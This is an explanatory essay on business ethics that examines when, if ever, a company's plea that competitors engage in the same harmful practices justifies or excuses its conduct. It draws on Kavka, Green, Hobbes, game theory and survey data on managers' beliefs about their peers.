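# The "everybody does it" defense in business ethics and its limits

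## What is a company claiming when it says "everybody does it"?

A company uses the "everybody does it" defense when it answers moral criticism of a harmful practice by saying that its competitors do the same. Companies use it in disputes over bank lending, pollution, overseas outsourcing and bluffing in negotiations. Philosophers who study business ethics have tried to work out when, if ever, the defense succeeds. They study matching, which means adopting a harmful or risky practice because competitors already follow it.

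Dermot Gleeson is a former chair of Allied Irish Bank (AIB), which critics faulted for lending too much to property developers before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2015 he told the Irish parliament that no bank could have stopped the bubble. He said that if AIB had announced it would make no more loans, rival banks would have taken its disappointed customers within a week, because "the competition was so fierce." Silver and Garofalo quote this testimony in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature* and point out that Gleeson fell well short of admitting a wrong or offering an excuse for one. He described what competitors would have done and left listeners to work out what followed from it.

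### Four uses of the phrase

A company that says "everybody does it" might be claiming quite different things. In *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991), the ethicist Ronald Green separates several uses of the phrase and credits the list to a colleague, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong.

A company may offer the phrase as evidence that the practice is harmless. If every bank in the country lends on these terms and none has failed, the terms are probably sound. This is a factual argument, and the crash showed that it was wrong about the Irish banks. The company may instead mean that the practice is a convention everyone involved understands, so it deceives nobody. Or it may concede that the practice is wrong and complain only that the authorities have singled out one offender for punishment, which does not defend the act itself. Finally, it may claim that the practice would be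 wrong if others refrained from it, but is permissible given what competitors are doing.

Companies tend to combine these claims, though they are hard to reconcile. An executive who believes that a practice is harmless has no need to plead competitive pressure, so pleading it more or less concedes that the practice does harm. Gleeson's remark makes most sense as a plea of pressure, though it is unclear whether the plea is meant to show that AIB acted permissibly or only that nobody should blame it.

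### Justification, excuse and mitigation

Philosophers use a pair of terms for that difference. A justification is a reason that makes an otherwise wrong act permissible in the circumstances. In the stock example, which comes from Kant, a murderer at the door asks where the intended victim is hiding. Kant thought that one must not lie even then, but as Sherwood observes in *A Lie Is a Lie*, almost everyone else thinks the lie is permissible and even obligatory.

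An excuse is a reason not to blame someone for a wrongful act. In an example from Silver and Garofalo, Jill spoons white powder into Mary's tea from a bag labeled "sugar", and the powder turns out to be poison. Poisoning Mary was still wrong, but it would be unfair to blame Jill. The bag was mislabeled through no fault of hers, so we cannot infer that she meant harm or did not care.

Mitigation is weaker than either, because it is a reason to reduce blame or punishment but not to drop blame altogether. A bookkeeper who falsifies an invoice after weeks of bullying by a supervisor deserves some blame, but less than one who does it for a bonus.

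A company with a justification has done nothing wrong and can carry on, while a company with only an excuse has still wronged somebody and ought to want the practice to end. Philosophers disagree about whether competitive pressure can justify a company's conduct or only excuse it. Silver and Garofalo report that Green treats people under such pressure as justified, while Joseph Heath, who wrote a later article on the same defense, treats them as excused. Silver and Garofalo lean towards excuse but leave the question open.

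The boundary between excuse and justification may also be less firm than the definitions suggest. *Excuse, justification and collapse* considers the worry that any excuse can be recast as a justification, and finds little prospect of decisively blocking this within morality, at least without help from a substantive moral theory. Ordinary listeners don't always keep the two separate either. In seven experiments, Turri and Blouw described people who broke a rule blamelessly, and roughly half of the participants denied that anyone had broken a rule. Turri and Blouw suggest that participants wanted to avoid blaming the blameless, even indirectly. A company under competitive pressure is seldom so plainly blameless, so the effect may be weaker for companies. Still, an audience that accepts a company's excuse may conclude that the practice was fine.

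### Convention and the poker analogy

If an appeal to convention works, the company needs no justification or excuse, because it has done nothing wrong. Conventions can determine whether an act is wrong, as Lovett (2025) shows in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity* with the example of bus stops. Londoners queue at rush hour, and anyone who jumps the queue acts wrongly. Romans do not queue, and whoever is quickest gets on, so pushing ahead there wrongs nobody. Holley (1997), in *Everyone's Doing It*, addresses the general question of how common practice bears on moral judgment. In business, it is difficult to say which practices resemble the Roman bus stop.

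In "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Albert Carr compared business to poker. Nobody thinks worse of a poker player for bluffing a friend out of a good hand, and nobody expects the game to follow the ethics that churches preach. Carr held that business likewise has "game ethics, different from the ethics of religion" (quoted in Lee 2006, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). A teaching outline of the article, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, separates its factual claims from its moral one. The factual claims are that business people commonly break ordinary moral rules, that many or most of them accept this, and that survival or success requires it (the outline treats these as two very different things). The moral claim is that they act rightly so long as they obey the law.

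There is some evidence for the factual part, at least for bluffing. Sherwood describes a simulation in which Aquino and Becker had 96 business students play a vehicle manufacturer buying aluminium hoods from a supplier. The students knew that the hood would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract less attractive to the supplier. When the supplier's side asked them directly how long the contract was likely to last, 2 percent told the truth, 43 percent concealed it and 55 percent lied. In a British survey by Mitchell and Chan, consumers judged lying about one's finances while haggling over a new car to be less wrong than any other lie on the list except lying about one's age to get a beer. These are small samples, and 55 percent is far from everybody, but many people evidently think that negotiation has looser rules.

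The moral claim needs more than that. Sherwood reads Carr's argument as resting on tacit consent, meaning that each player who sits down at the table gives up a right not to be lied to. Only the holder of a right can give it up, so the argument requires that everyone has in fact consented, and some people plainly have not, such as a naive teenager buying a first used car. Expecting a lie is also not the same as consenting to it. Someone who commutes through a high-crime neighbourhood may expect a mugging but has not consented to one. Sherwood concedes something to Carr in the case of the tourist bazaar, where all the bargainers know how haggling works and can do without the goods. But most people cannot do without a job or a home, and a manager whose job includes negotiating cannot simply leave the game.

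Sherwood also argues that a real agreement not to expect the truth would make lying pointless. Suppose a salesman, Zach, tells a customer that other buyers are interested in a machine when none are. If both had truly agreed that such statements carry no warranty of truth, the customer would ignore the statement and Zach would have no reason to make it. Zach lies because he hopes the customer will believe him, at least a little.

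The most damaging criticism of the wider defense, though, concerns people outside the game. In poker, the players bear most of the losses, but if Zach's medicine-packaging machine costs more, patients and taxpayers will probably pay more for drugs. *Business and Game-Playing* (Koehn, 1997) is among the works that reject the analogy with games as false. Even if every Irish bank and developer had understood and accepted the lending habits of the boom, the households that lived through the crash had not. Lovett's account of why conventions bind supports this criticism. It holds that a convention has moral force because following it is a way of doing one's fair share towards something that people owe each other collectively, such as a fair division of places on the bus. It is hard to see what shared obligation competitors meet by passing risks on to strangers.

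Some defenders of bluffing have adopted a narrower position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry, Thomas Carson permits negotiators to misstate their bargaining position only if they have good reason to believe that the other side is misstating its own. He justifies this as self-defense, because honesty would put the negotiator at a significant disadvantage that nobody has to accept. The argument is now that matching the other side's conduct is permissible under pressure, not that convention allows it. But Carson's negotiator deceives someone who is practising the same deceit, which is not true of most corporate cases. A bank that copies its rivals' lending, or a factory that copies their pollution, harms people who have done nothing to it.

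### Why competition produces the plea

A simple model shows where the pressure comes from. Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or cut corners. In the illustrative numbers below, higher payoffs are better for the firm, and higher harm is worse for outsiders. Outsiders are people who are harmed by the practice but don't compete in it, such as customers or the public.

| What the firms do | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Harm to outsiders |
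|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A cuts corners, B is careful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A is careful, B cuts corners | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Both cut corners | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. Either way, A gains a point by cutting corners, and the same holds for B. So both cut corners and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they could have had by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

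In the bottom row, each manager can truthfully say that the company would lose by being careful alone. But A would have had an incentive to cut corners even if B had been careful. A firm that moves from 1 to 2 is protecting itself against a rival, while one that moves from 3 to 4 is taking advantage of a rival's restraint. Once both firms are in the bottom row, either can blame the other, and an observer who sees only their current conduct cannot tell which one started it.

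The firms' payoffs don't include the harm to outsiders in the last column, so raising the harm in the bottom row from 10 to 1,000 would give neither firm a new reason to change course. Subtracting the harm from the firms' combined payoffs leaves 6 when both are careful, 0 when one cuts corners and minus 6 when both do. With these numbers, a firm that stops matching its rival's corner-cutting gives up one point and spares outsiders five. But the harm may stay at 10 if the careful firm's customers switch to the rival, as Gleeson said AIB's borrowers would have done.

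Real cases can follow this pattern with far more at stake for the firms. Silver and Garofalo cite Heath's example of the American pulp and paper industry around 2009 and 2010, when regulatory loopholes rewarded companies for burning more fossil fuel in production. Companies took the reward to avoid bankruptcy, although the environmental damage was clear.

### Hobbes and "certain ruin"

Facing bankruptcy is a much better excuse than facing a year of low profits, but the table doesn't distinguish them, since a payoff of 1 could stand for either. The model also doesn't explain why being in a prisoner's dilemma should excuse anyone. Silver and Garofalo criticize purely game-theoretic treatments for this. Like the ethicist Gregory Kavka in 1983 and Green and Heath later, they turn instead to Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651.

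Hobbes imagined people living with no common authority to make and enforce rules, a condition later writers call the state of nature. Even people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to compete there, because they cannot hold out for long by defense alone while others keep adding to their power. The moral rules that let people live in peace, which Hobbes calls the laws of nature, always bind in conscience, so everyone must want to see them kept. But they do not always bind in action, because a person who kept them where nobody else did would fall prey to others and bring about his own "certain ruin," which Hobbes holds that no one has to do.

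Hobbes's permission has limits. Green notes that in the same passage, Hobbes requires anyone with "sufficient security" that others will keep the rules to keep them too. Silver and Garofalo read the permission as also requiring a threat to a vital interest. Hobbes counts the means to a reasonably comfortable life as well as survival, but on their reading the permission does not cover getting ahead of others or merely avoiding being the sucker.

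The plea also depends on who would be ruined. A manager in a country with working courts and unemployment benefits is not in Hobbes's condition, since the manager's vital interests are usually safe even if the company fails. Silver and Garofalo conclude that only the company itself could make the plea, and then only if a company can have vital interests of its own, which many philosophers deny. Suppose that AIB did have such interests. Gleeson told the parliament that a halt to lending would have damaged the bank, though less than the crash did. In Hobbes's terms, the bank would have suffered a loss rather than ruin if it had stopped keeping up with its rivals.

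## Is everybody really doing it?

Gleeson's plea depends on how other banks were lending. If AIB's rivals had been cautious, AIB would have had nobody to keep up with, and the competition he described could not have justified or excused its lending.

Taken literally, "everybody does it" is false as soon as one competitor refrains, but Green requires only that the practice be common enough that refusing would seem pointless or self-destructive. Because this threshold depends on the consequences of refusing, it cannot be a fixed percentage. A butcher may be in trouble if a single large rival next door sells mislabeled meat at half the price, while a company with very loyal customers might stay honest among twenty cheats and lose little business. Much also depends on what the manager believes competitors are doing, and that belief may be wrong.

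### Who counts as "everybody"?

Suppose ten companies make paint, and company A is deciding whether to dump its used solvent in a river. Three of its nine competitors already dump theirs, while the other six still follow the rule against it. The three that dump account for 60 percent of national sales, and two of them are A's only competitors in its region. A's manager can truthfully tell a reporter that a third of A's competitors dump, that the companies with most of the market dump, or that both of A's regional competitors dump.

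The right figure depends on what A expects to happen if it refuses. If A fears losing customers, its direct rivals matter most, since its customers can only go to them. The six compliers still matter because they show that a paint company can dispose of its solvent properly and stay in business, at least in some markets. If A's point is that its restraint would do nothing for the river, it should count barrels of solvent rather than companies.

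A manager might also point to the worst rival. Every industry has one, so this version of the claim is nearly always true and gives us little information. If every company measured itself against the worst one, the worst conduct would become the standard. A ruthless competitor can be a real threat if it is big enough or has low enough prices, but a company facing one should name it and explain the threat.

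Executives judge some competitors' ethics more harshly than others'. Laczniak, Berkowitz and colleagues (1995), in *The Ethics of Business*, analyzed a 1992 Gallup telephone poll of 1,053 American adults and 100 chief executives of large companies. Fifty-one percent of the chief executives thought American companies had better ethics than Japanese ones, compared with 27 percent of the public. But most of the chief executives rated American companies about the same as foreign companies in industrialized countries generally. An executive with these views could complain of unscrupulous competition from Japan, but would have a harder time making that complaint about foreign competitors as a whole.

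### How the description changes the count

How the practice is described matters as much as which competitors are chosen. In Aquino and Becker's negotiation exercise, just over half of the business students lied, but 98 percent failed to tell the truth. A student defending a lie would naturally cite the 98 percent, although that figure includes students who kept quiet without lying.

Business surveys have the same problem. The Trusted Professional's *42 Percent of Execs OK With Some Unethical Behavior to Meet Targets* reports on a 2016 global fraud survey in which 42 percent would justify at least one act from a list. The list ran from offering customers more flexible returns, which may be harmless, to backdating a contract, which creates a false document. Asked about paying cash to win or keep business, 16 percent of finance staff below the level of chief financial officer said they would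 do it, but they are a different group of people, so the wording can't account for the whole drop. The share who would justify something on the list was 80 percent in Malaysia, 32 percent in the United States and 4 percent in Brazil. All of these figures measure what people say they would accept, which may be quite different from what their companies do.

Reports of observed misconduct come closer to measuring actual conduct. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, as reproduced by the University of Northern Iowa, 7 percent of respondents reported seeing environmental violations, 5 percent reported misrepresented financial records and 4 percent reported bribes to public officials. We can't convert these figures into shares of companies, because twenty employees may notice the same violation and a well-hidden bribe may go unnoticed. Still, the percentages are far below what "everybody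 does it" implies.

A company using this defense should describe the practice in terms of the harm its critics complain about. AIB's critics said that it lent too much to property developers, so Gleeson needed to show that rival banks were lending as recklessly. Showing that every bank lent to developers, which may well be true, would not have been enough, because nobody blamed AIB simply for doing that.

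### What managers believe about other managers

Managers who say that everybody does it are mostly reporting an impression, since few companies have audited their competitors. Researchers have been collecting such impressions for more than sixty years.

In 1961 the *Harvard Business Review* published a survey by Raymond Baumhart, a Jesuit priest and then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School. According to Time, the 1,700 businessmen overwhelmingly gave proper answers for themselves but were deeply skeptical that "the other fellow" would live up to the same standards. Baumhart's later book on the research, *An Honest Profit* (1968), gives figures for several cases. He asked half of the executives what they would do or think themselves, and the other half what the average executive would.

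| Response | Answering for themselves | Answering for the average executive |
|---|---|---|
| Would probably hire a competitor's employee who knows the details of a valuable discovery | 49% | 69% |
| Would choose advertising that presents the product as a sign of the buyer's superiority | 12% | 32% |
| Padding an expense account is unacceptable | 85% | 62% |
| Padding is acceptable if other executives in the company do it | 6% | 25% |

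The last row is close to a direct test of the "everybody does it" defense, although it concerns colleagues rather than competitors. Hardly any executives accepted the defense for themselves, but they thought a quarter of their peers would.

Brenner and Molander repeated the exercise in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1977, with 1,227 responses, and again found that executives rated their peers' ethics below their own. Fifteen years later, Tyson reported the same pattern among 495 college students and practicing accountants in *Does Believing that Everyone Else is Less Ethical have an Impact*. Participants rated how often they and most managers would do ten questionable things to protect a manager's job, on a scale from 0 (always) to 4 (never). They rated themselves closer to "never" on all ten. For releasing a product that might be dangerous, the average was 3.75 for themselves and 2.61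 for most managers. The widest gap was for blaming a subordinate for one's own mistake, where they averaged 3.27 for themselves and 1.91 for most managers.

People can't, on average, behave better than their peers, so some of the answers must be wrong, but these surveys don't show which. Executives may be too cynical about their peers. They may also be flattering themselves, in which case the 69 percent who "would probably hire" the competitor's employee could be closer to the truth than the 49 percent. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring what people actually do.

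*You Think Others Lie Far More Than They Do*, by Martuza and colleagues, compares people's guesses about lying with an estimate of how many actually lie. It uses a die-rolling game, a standard test of honesty. Players usually roll in private and benefit from misreporting the result. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can estimate how many there are because a fair die produces each number about equally often. When asked what share of people would lie, 285 managers, including directors and vice presidents, guessed 55 percent on average, 25 percentage points too high. A die game is very different from a market, and the managers were guessing about people in general rather than rival companies. But self-flattery can't explain their error, since nobody was rating their own honesty. The result suggests that at least part of the gap in the older surveys comes from excessive cynicism.

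### How a false belief can become true

Psychologists call a related mistake pluralistic ignorance. People privately reject a practice but go along with it in public, and each takes the others' silence as approval. Halbesleben and Buckley (2004), in *Pluralistic ignorance*, trace the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s and note that management researchers took it up only much later.

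This is a mistake about what others think, while the managers in the die-rolling study were wrong about what others do. A practice can be common without being accepted. Every company in an industry might pay bribes, for example, even though every manager in it hates doing so. A company could then truthfully say that everybody does it, but could not defend the bribes as a convention that the players had agreed to.

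The 1992 Gallup poll suggests how this could happen in business. More than 70 percent of both chief executives and the public said that misleading advertising, environmental harm and padded expense accounts were always wrong. But 46 percent of the public and 29 percent of chief executives thought that employees who discover wrongdoing at work typically mind their own business. If people object privately but say nothing, a newcomer could easily conclude that nobody minds.

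A mistaken belief of this kind can also change people's own attitudes. The Behavioral Scientist's *pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller in which students thought they were less comfortable with campus drinking than their peers were. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly thought was the norm, but the women's did not.

A false belief that misconduct is common could make it common. Suppose ten companies bill the same client, and two of them pad their invoices. Each of the other eight would start padding if it believed that at least half of its nine competitors did. If all eight know the true figure, nothing changes. But if in January they all believe that six of their competitors are padding, all eight start, and by December all ten companies pad their invoices. Publishing the true figure in January would have prevented this,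 but publishing it in December would only confirm the belief that padding is common.

Real people may not be so quick to copy a colleague's dishonesty. In the second stage of Tyson's study, participants read a case in which acting dishonestly would improve their chance of promotion if a colleague was dishonest too. They said what they would do and what they expected the colleague to do. About 2 percent of those who expected the colleague to be honest chose to cheat (7 of 333), compared with about 16 percent of those who expected the colleague to cheat (25 of 159).

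Tyson nevertheless concluded that believing others to be less ethical has little effect on conduct, because honest participants had placed themselves further above "most managers" in the earlier questionnaire than dishonest ones had. But a company that says "everybody does it" is describing what it expects from particular rivals, so the expectation about the colleague seems more relevant, and on that measure the difference is roughly eightfold. This doesn't prove that the expectation caused the cheating, since people who are inclined to cheat may assume that others are like them. The case was also hypothetical, and nearly half of the participants had less than a year of full-time work experience. Expecting rivals to break a rule may make people more likely to break it, but 84 percent of the participants who expected to be cheated still chose to be honest.

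To separate cause from coincidence, an experimenter has to change what people believe, so Martuza and colleagues gave managers the true figures on how many people had lied. In five of six hypothetical business scenarios, managers who learned the figures showed significantly less support for strict monitoring and other restrictions on people's freedom. Correcting managers' beliefs about how dishonest others are can therefore change what they favor doing about it. But the experiment measured support for policing other people, so it doesn't show that the managers would also have cheated less themselves.

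### What a company would have to show

Given how far managers can misjudge other people, a company that relies on the premise that everybody does it needs better evidence than its own managers' sense of the industry. It should specify the practice, including the feature that causes harm, and say which competitors it means and why they are the relevant ones. It also needs a count, from inspections, court records or disclosures, of how many of them follow the practice and how many don't. The count should reflect conditions when the company adopted the practice. A company that started padding its invoices in January, when two competitors were doing so, can't rely on a count from December, especially if its own example helped persuade the others to start.

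The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, assembled part of such a count in the mid-1970s, as American companies were admitting to bribes and other improper payments. Its staff analyzed filings from 89 corporations that had mentioned questionable or illegal payments and practices, foreign or domestic, as of April 21, 1976, and the SEC reported the results to a congressional committee (SEC, 1976). It warned that others might draw different conclusions from the same filings about how widespread and serious the problem was, and gave the committee the underlying documents so that it could judge for itself.

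Eighty-nine is a large number of corporations to have disclosed such payments, and it could be an undercount, since some companies presumably paid bribes and kept quiet. But it combines foreign and domestic payments, and on its own it doesn't show how many companies paid nobody. To support a claim in 1976 that everybody bribed foreign officials, an exporter would have had to find out how many of the 89 were bidding against it for the same contracts, and how many other bidders had refused to pay.

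## When may a company match its rivals' wrongdoing?

Suppose an exporter in 1976 had made that count and found that every other serious bidder was paying the minister. This would not have shown that the exporter was permitted to pay too. Kavka and Green have made the two fullest attempts to say when a company may match its rivals' wrongdoing. Both think matching is sometimes permissible, but only under conditions that many companies would have trouble meeting.

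### Morality as mutual restraint

Kavka argues in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983) that an act that would be wrong in isolation can become permissible because other people are doing the same kind of thing. For example, locking someone up is normally wrong, but a state may lock up a kidnapper after a fair trial. This isn't a contradiction, because Kavka doesn't claim that an act can be right and also wrong all things considered.

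Kavka borrows a case from a novel in which two distrustful rivals are stuck in an elevator, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. Pointing a gun at someone is normally wrong, but here each rival's gun makes it reasonable for the other to keep aiming, so both act permissibly. They may even have gotten into this position without doing anything wrong. For example, a usually reliable source might have mistakenly told each of them that the other was armed and out to kill, and each might then have bought a gun legally and drawn it for protection.

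These examples rest on a view Kavka shares with Hobbes, that much of morality works as a system of restraints from which everyone benefits. A rule against theft stops you from stealing, but it also stops others from stealing from you, and most people gain more than they lose. You could gain still more by free-riding, or breaking the rule while others keep it. Societies discourage free-riding by punishing it and by raising people to value fair play, but some people always get away with it, and those who keep the rule lose ground to them. Kavka argues that if those who kept the rule then break it at the free-riders' expense, they do the free-riders no injustice, and the free-riders have no right to complain.

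Kavka therefore separates two kinds of violation. Someone commits an offensive violation by breaking a moral rule to gain an advantage over those who keep it, which Kavka considers unfair and deserving of punishment. Someone commits a defensive violation by breaking a moral rule to avoid losing out to others who already break it. He thinks defensive violations are often permissible, especially when vital interests are at stake. In the earlier model of two firms, the move from 3 to 4 is an offensive violation and the move from 1 to 2 is a defensive one.

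Kavka suspected that many business people reason along these lines, though more crudely. They assume that competitors will always bend and break the rules and that a company must do the same to survive, so they conclude that ordinary moral standards don't apply in business. Kavka agreed that a rival's wrongdoing can change what a company may do, but it doesn't follow that the company may do anything. Offensive violations remain wrong, and defensive ones are permissible only in certain circumstances.

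### The widget maker

Kavka's main example is a manufacturer who has contracted to sell widgets, for non-military use, to an honest foreign government. The life's work of the manufacturer and of many loyal subordinates depends on the sale. Then an election or a coup brings a more corrupt group to power, and the new officials demand bribes. They point out, correctly, that many foreign widget companies regularly pay bribes and would gladly take over the deal.

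In the example, no court or regulator can restrain the foreign competitors, and the manufacturer's own country has no law against bribing foreign officials. Backing out wouldn't help the country's citizens, because another company would pay instead. Kavka concludes that the bribe would be purely defensive and permissible. He compares the bribe to Lockheed's payments to Japanese officials, and he reaches a similar verdict on Italian companies that understate their profits to tax authorities who expect them to.

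The verdict depends heavily on these details. Kavka says it becomes "highly debatable" whether the manufacturer may pay if refusing might set off an investigation that drove the corrupt officials from office. The assumption about the law matters too. The United States banned bribes to foreign officials in 1977, six years before the article appeared, so an American manufacturer could not have relied on the example as it stands. Kavka says only that illegality "would complicate" the moral assessment.

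Silver and Garofalo accept that losing a life's work would be painful for the manufacturer, but they think calling this the loss of a vital interest stretches the term implausibly. If they are right, the example shows less than Kavka hoped, since most owners of failed companies still have food, shelter and a chance to start again. But Silver and Garofalo count what makes a life worth living as a vital interest, so Kavka might be right about someone who has spent forty years building a company.

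### Kavka's four restrictions

Kavka finds two limits on defensive violations in Hobbes and adds two that apply to companies.

A company may not break a rule to protect itself from cheating rivals if a legal authority effectively enforces that rule. Enforcement keeps free-riding to a minimum, so companies that comply have little to fear, and they can take cheating competitors to court. The restriction depends on how much wrongdoing the legal system prevents, because a ban that nobody enforces leaves an honest company as exposed as no ban at all.

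The company must also be vulnerable to its rivals. In Hobbes's state of nature, people are equal enough that any of them could destroy any other, but companies in a market are often less equal. Kavka notes that many are so large, diversified or dominant that their competitors' cheating doesn't realistically threaten their survival or healthy profits. If such a company joins in the cheating, it is acting offensively, even if its managers call it self-defense.

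The next restriction is that the company's collapse would have to seriously damage the vital interests of its owners and employees. Kavka thinks that the right of self-defense belongs primarily to individuals and that a company has one only because these people do, so without such damage its survival carries no significant moral weight. He presumes that in most cases the damage would be serious enough. Silver and Garofalo think that a welfare state usually prevents such damage, so they would find that far fewer companies meet this restriction.

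Kavka's last restriction, which he says Hobbes overlooked, is that the interests at stake for the violator must outweigh the harm to innocent people and the unfairness to compliers, the competitors that still keep the rule. This restriction limits the defense more than his others do. In the original elevator and widget cases, the people who suffer most from the violation are themselves violators. Keeping the guns raised would be much harder to defend if the elevator were full of children who could die in a shootout.

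A defensive violation wrongs rivals that obey the rule in a way that it doesn't wrong bystanders. Suppose that a company starts paying bribes because two of its rivals do, while a third refuses. The company is only catching up with the two that pay, but it is also taking business from the one that refuses, which is exactly what the original cheats did to it. Kavka finds it ironic that a company that breaks a rule to avoid being the victim of free-riders becomes a free-rider itself.

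A company that matches its rivals' wrongdoing may also lead others to do the same. Suppose ten companies report their profits honestly until one begins to understate them. A second follows once it sees one company cheat, a third once it sees two, and so on until all ten understate their profits. Nine of them can truthfully say that they were only responding to others. But if the third company had held out, the remaining seven would have stayed honest too. A series of violations, nearly all of them defensive, can therefore destroy a practice that benefited everyone.

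Kavka counts the risk of such a collapse among the harms a company has to weigh. He also concludes that leaders of prominent companies have a special responsibility to keep to ethical standards, because others are more likely to imitate those companies. For instance, if most American companies report their profits in full, and this works better than the Italian system, prominent American business leaders have a special obligation to keep reporting theirs in full.

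Kavka leaves the weight of each consideration to the reader's wider theory of ethics. His wording is also slightly ambiguous about whether a company's interests must outweigh the harm to others and the unfairness to compliers separately or together. If the company's survival counts for 10 on some moral scale, and the harm and the unfairness count for 6 each, its interests outweigh either one but not both combined. Kavka's own application suggests that he would add them up.

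In that application, Company X, under pressure from an unscrupulous competitor, Y, is considering deceptive advertising for a dangerous or harmful product. The advertising would hurt consumers and put an honest competitor, Z, at a serious disadvantage. X is only somewhat vulnerable to Y. It could go to court, though that might not work, and its owners and employees might cope if the company failed. It is unclear whether the harm from X's failure would outweigh the harm to consumers and Z. No single restriction clearly rules out the advertising, but Kavka judges that together they do. He adds that a substantial number of real situations are likely to resemble this one.

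This reasoning puts the burden of uncertainty on the company that wants to break the rule, which seems right, since the people it would harm haven't agreed to bear the risk. Kavka allows some leniency when a violator has a great deal at stake and the harm to others barely outweighs it. The violation is still impermissible, but it may be appropriate to excuse the violator or reduce the punishment.

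### Can anyone tell defense from offense?

Kavka distinguishes offensive from defensive violations by their motives, but companies don't always know or admit their own motives. In a passage that Silver and Garofalo quote, Heath complains that an observer can't tell the two apart, because the only difference is "what is going through your mind". Each company will tend to see its rivals' conduct as offensive and its own as defensive. Heath therefore thinks the distinction may make matters worse by letting every company feel entitled to cheat.

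The problem is harder when a company breaks a rule before its rivals do. Hobbes required only that nobody could be sure others would keep the rule, not that they had already broken it. On that reading, a company could start a harmful practice because it suspected that its rivals were about to, and still call this defense. Silver and Garofalo accept that such conduct is sometimes excusable. To limit the excuse, they ask whether reasonable managers in the company's position would have foreseen a real competitive disadvantage, and whether they had a less unethical way to avoid it. This test is less subjective than Kavka's distinction, but it excuses some conduct that Kavka would condemn, since he requires that others already be breaking the rule.

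Heath's objection has less force against Kavka's whole account than against the distinction alone. Outsiders can't see a manager's motives, but they can find out how well a regulator enforces a rule, how large a company's reserves are and whom the practice hurts. A company's conduct also gives some evidence of its motives. If it is only defending itself, it has good reason to want its rivals to stop, and it should be willing to report them or press for enforcement. According to Silver and Garofalo, Heath requires something similar, allowing the excuse only to companies that have lobbied for rules that would have prevented the wrongdoing. A company that has lobbied against such rules will struggle to convince anyone that it matches its rivals reluctantly.

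### Green's five conditions

Green's *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* approaches the problem from the other end. Kavka starts with self-defense and works out its limits, while Green looks for the conditions under which common practice justifies conduct that would otherwise be undesirable. In plain words, his five conditions are:

1. Refusing to match would unavoidably cause the company serious harm or loss.
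2. Matching would not do harm to others out of proportion to the loss it avoids.
3. Matching would not encourage others to behave badly.
4. Refusing would not discourage others from behaving badly.
5. Refusing would unavoidably bring serious harm on other people.

The first condition is the ruin test, which Green connects with Hobbes's "certain ruin". The hardship must be unavoidable, and Green says that judging this takes a reasonable and impartial weighing of the alternatives. A hardship is unavoidable if the company could escape it only by going out of business, but not if it could do so with some effort. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes writes that a company undercut by a lawbreaking rival could sue, lobby for stricter enforcement, publicly shame the rival, cut other costs or produce on a smaller scale. Any of these may fail, but a company that hasn't considered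 them can't say that its loss was unavoidable.

The limit on harm to others is familiar from self-defense, where you may not shoot someone to avoid a black eye. Green notes that the philosopher Marcus Singer recognized it as a restraint on physical violence when nobody's life is in danger.

The conditions on encouraging and discouraging others both concern a company's influence. Green draws on the philosopher Kurt Baier, who argued that the only reason to refrain from some kinds of conduct is to prevent their bad consequences. If others won't refrain, those consequences will follow anyway, and nobody has a reason to make the sacrifice. Green thinks this argument is incomplete, because a refusal that prevents no harm directly may still discourage others. The futility test is whether refusing to match others' wrongdoing would leave their conduct unchanged. Green also draws on another philosopher,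 Jonathan Glover, for the opposite influence, in which a person's bad conduct encourages others by contributing to an "amoral climate".

Green adds a requirement that he finds missing in Glover and uncertain in Baier. A company has to consider how its conduct would influence others if everyone knew about it, even if nobody is likely to find out. The publicity test, which comes from this requirement, is whether the case for matching would still hold if everyone knew of it. A secret bribe may set no example, but if companies in the same position could pay bribes openly, many others might follow.

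### Why the last condition can create a duty

A company that meets the first four conditions may match its rivals, but it doesn't have to. If it refuses, it bears the loss itself, and people are generally free to accept a loss for the sake of a principle. The Italian bank manager in Kavka's tax example reported honestly and paid more tax than the bank owed. Kavka admires the manager's honesty but denies that morality required it.

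A manager has no right to accept harm on other people's behalf, so if refusing to match rivals would leave others much worse off, matching may become a duty. Green recognizes that the ruin test can sometimes create such a duty too. A manager responsible for other people in a firm or community may be obliged to protect them from the consequences of refusing, even if that means taking part in an undesirable practice.

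The condition about harm to others is related to the replacement argument, the claim that if we don't do it, someone else will, perhaps with worse results. Green knew this argument could be dangerous and thought of it as the "*Judenrat* condition", after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe during the Holocaust. Council members often argued that they had to cooperate with German crimes because the Germans would otherwise take direct control and inflict worse suffering. Green considers the argument logically valid, but he observes that its factual claim usually turned out to be tragically wrong. A company that uses the argument in far less desperate circumstances should expect people to ask for good evidence of what would happen if it refused to take part.

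### How the conditions fit together

Green calls his conditions *prima facie*, meaning that each counts in favor of a conclusion but other considerations can outweigh it. The conditions can therefore conflict, and an impartial judge has to weigh them against each other.

Green illustrates this with a case by Bernard Williams, in which a murderer offers to spare twenty people if you kill one. If only the harm caused by refusing mattered, you would apparently have to kill. Williams resisted that conclusion, and in Green's view he could do so only by abandoning reasoning about consequences and appealing to the character of the person who acts. Green thinks Williams didn't need to do this. If people were known to give in to such offers, anyone who wanted a killing done could recruit an innocent person by threatening to do something worse. A rule of accepting such offers would therefore encourage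 murderers, and that has to be weighed against the twenty lives.

A strict consequentialist would object that if the murderer's offer is unique and nobody will ever hear of it, your decision encourages no one, so twenty actual lives outweigh the hypothetical future murderers. Green would have to reply that someone who claims to be justified implicitly puts forward a public rule that anyone in similar circumstances could follow, and has to judge the conduct by the effects of that rule as well as by its own effects.

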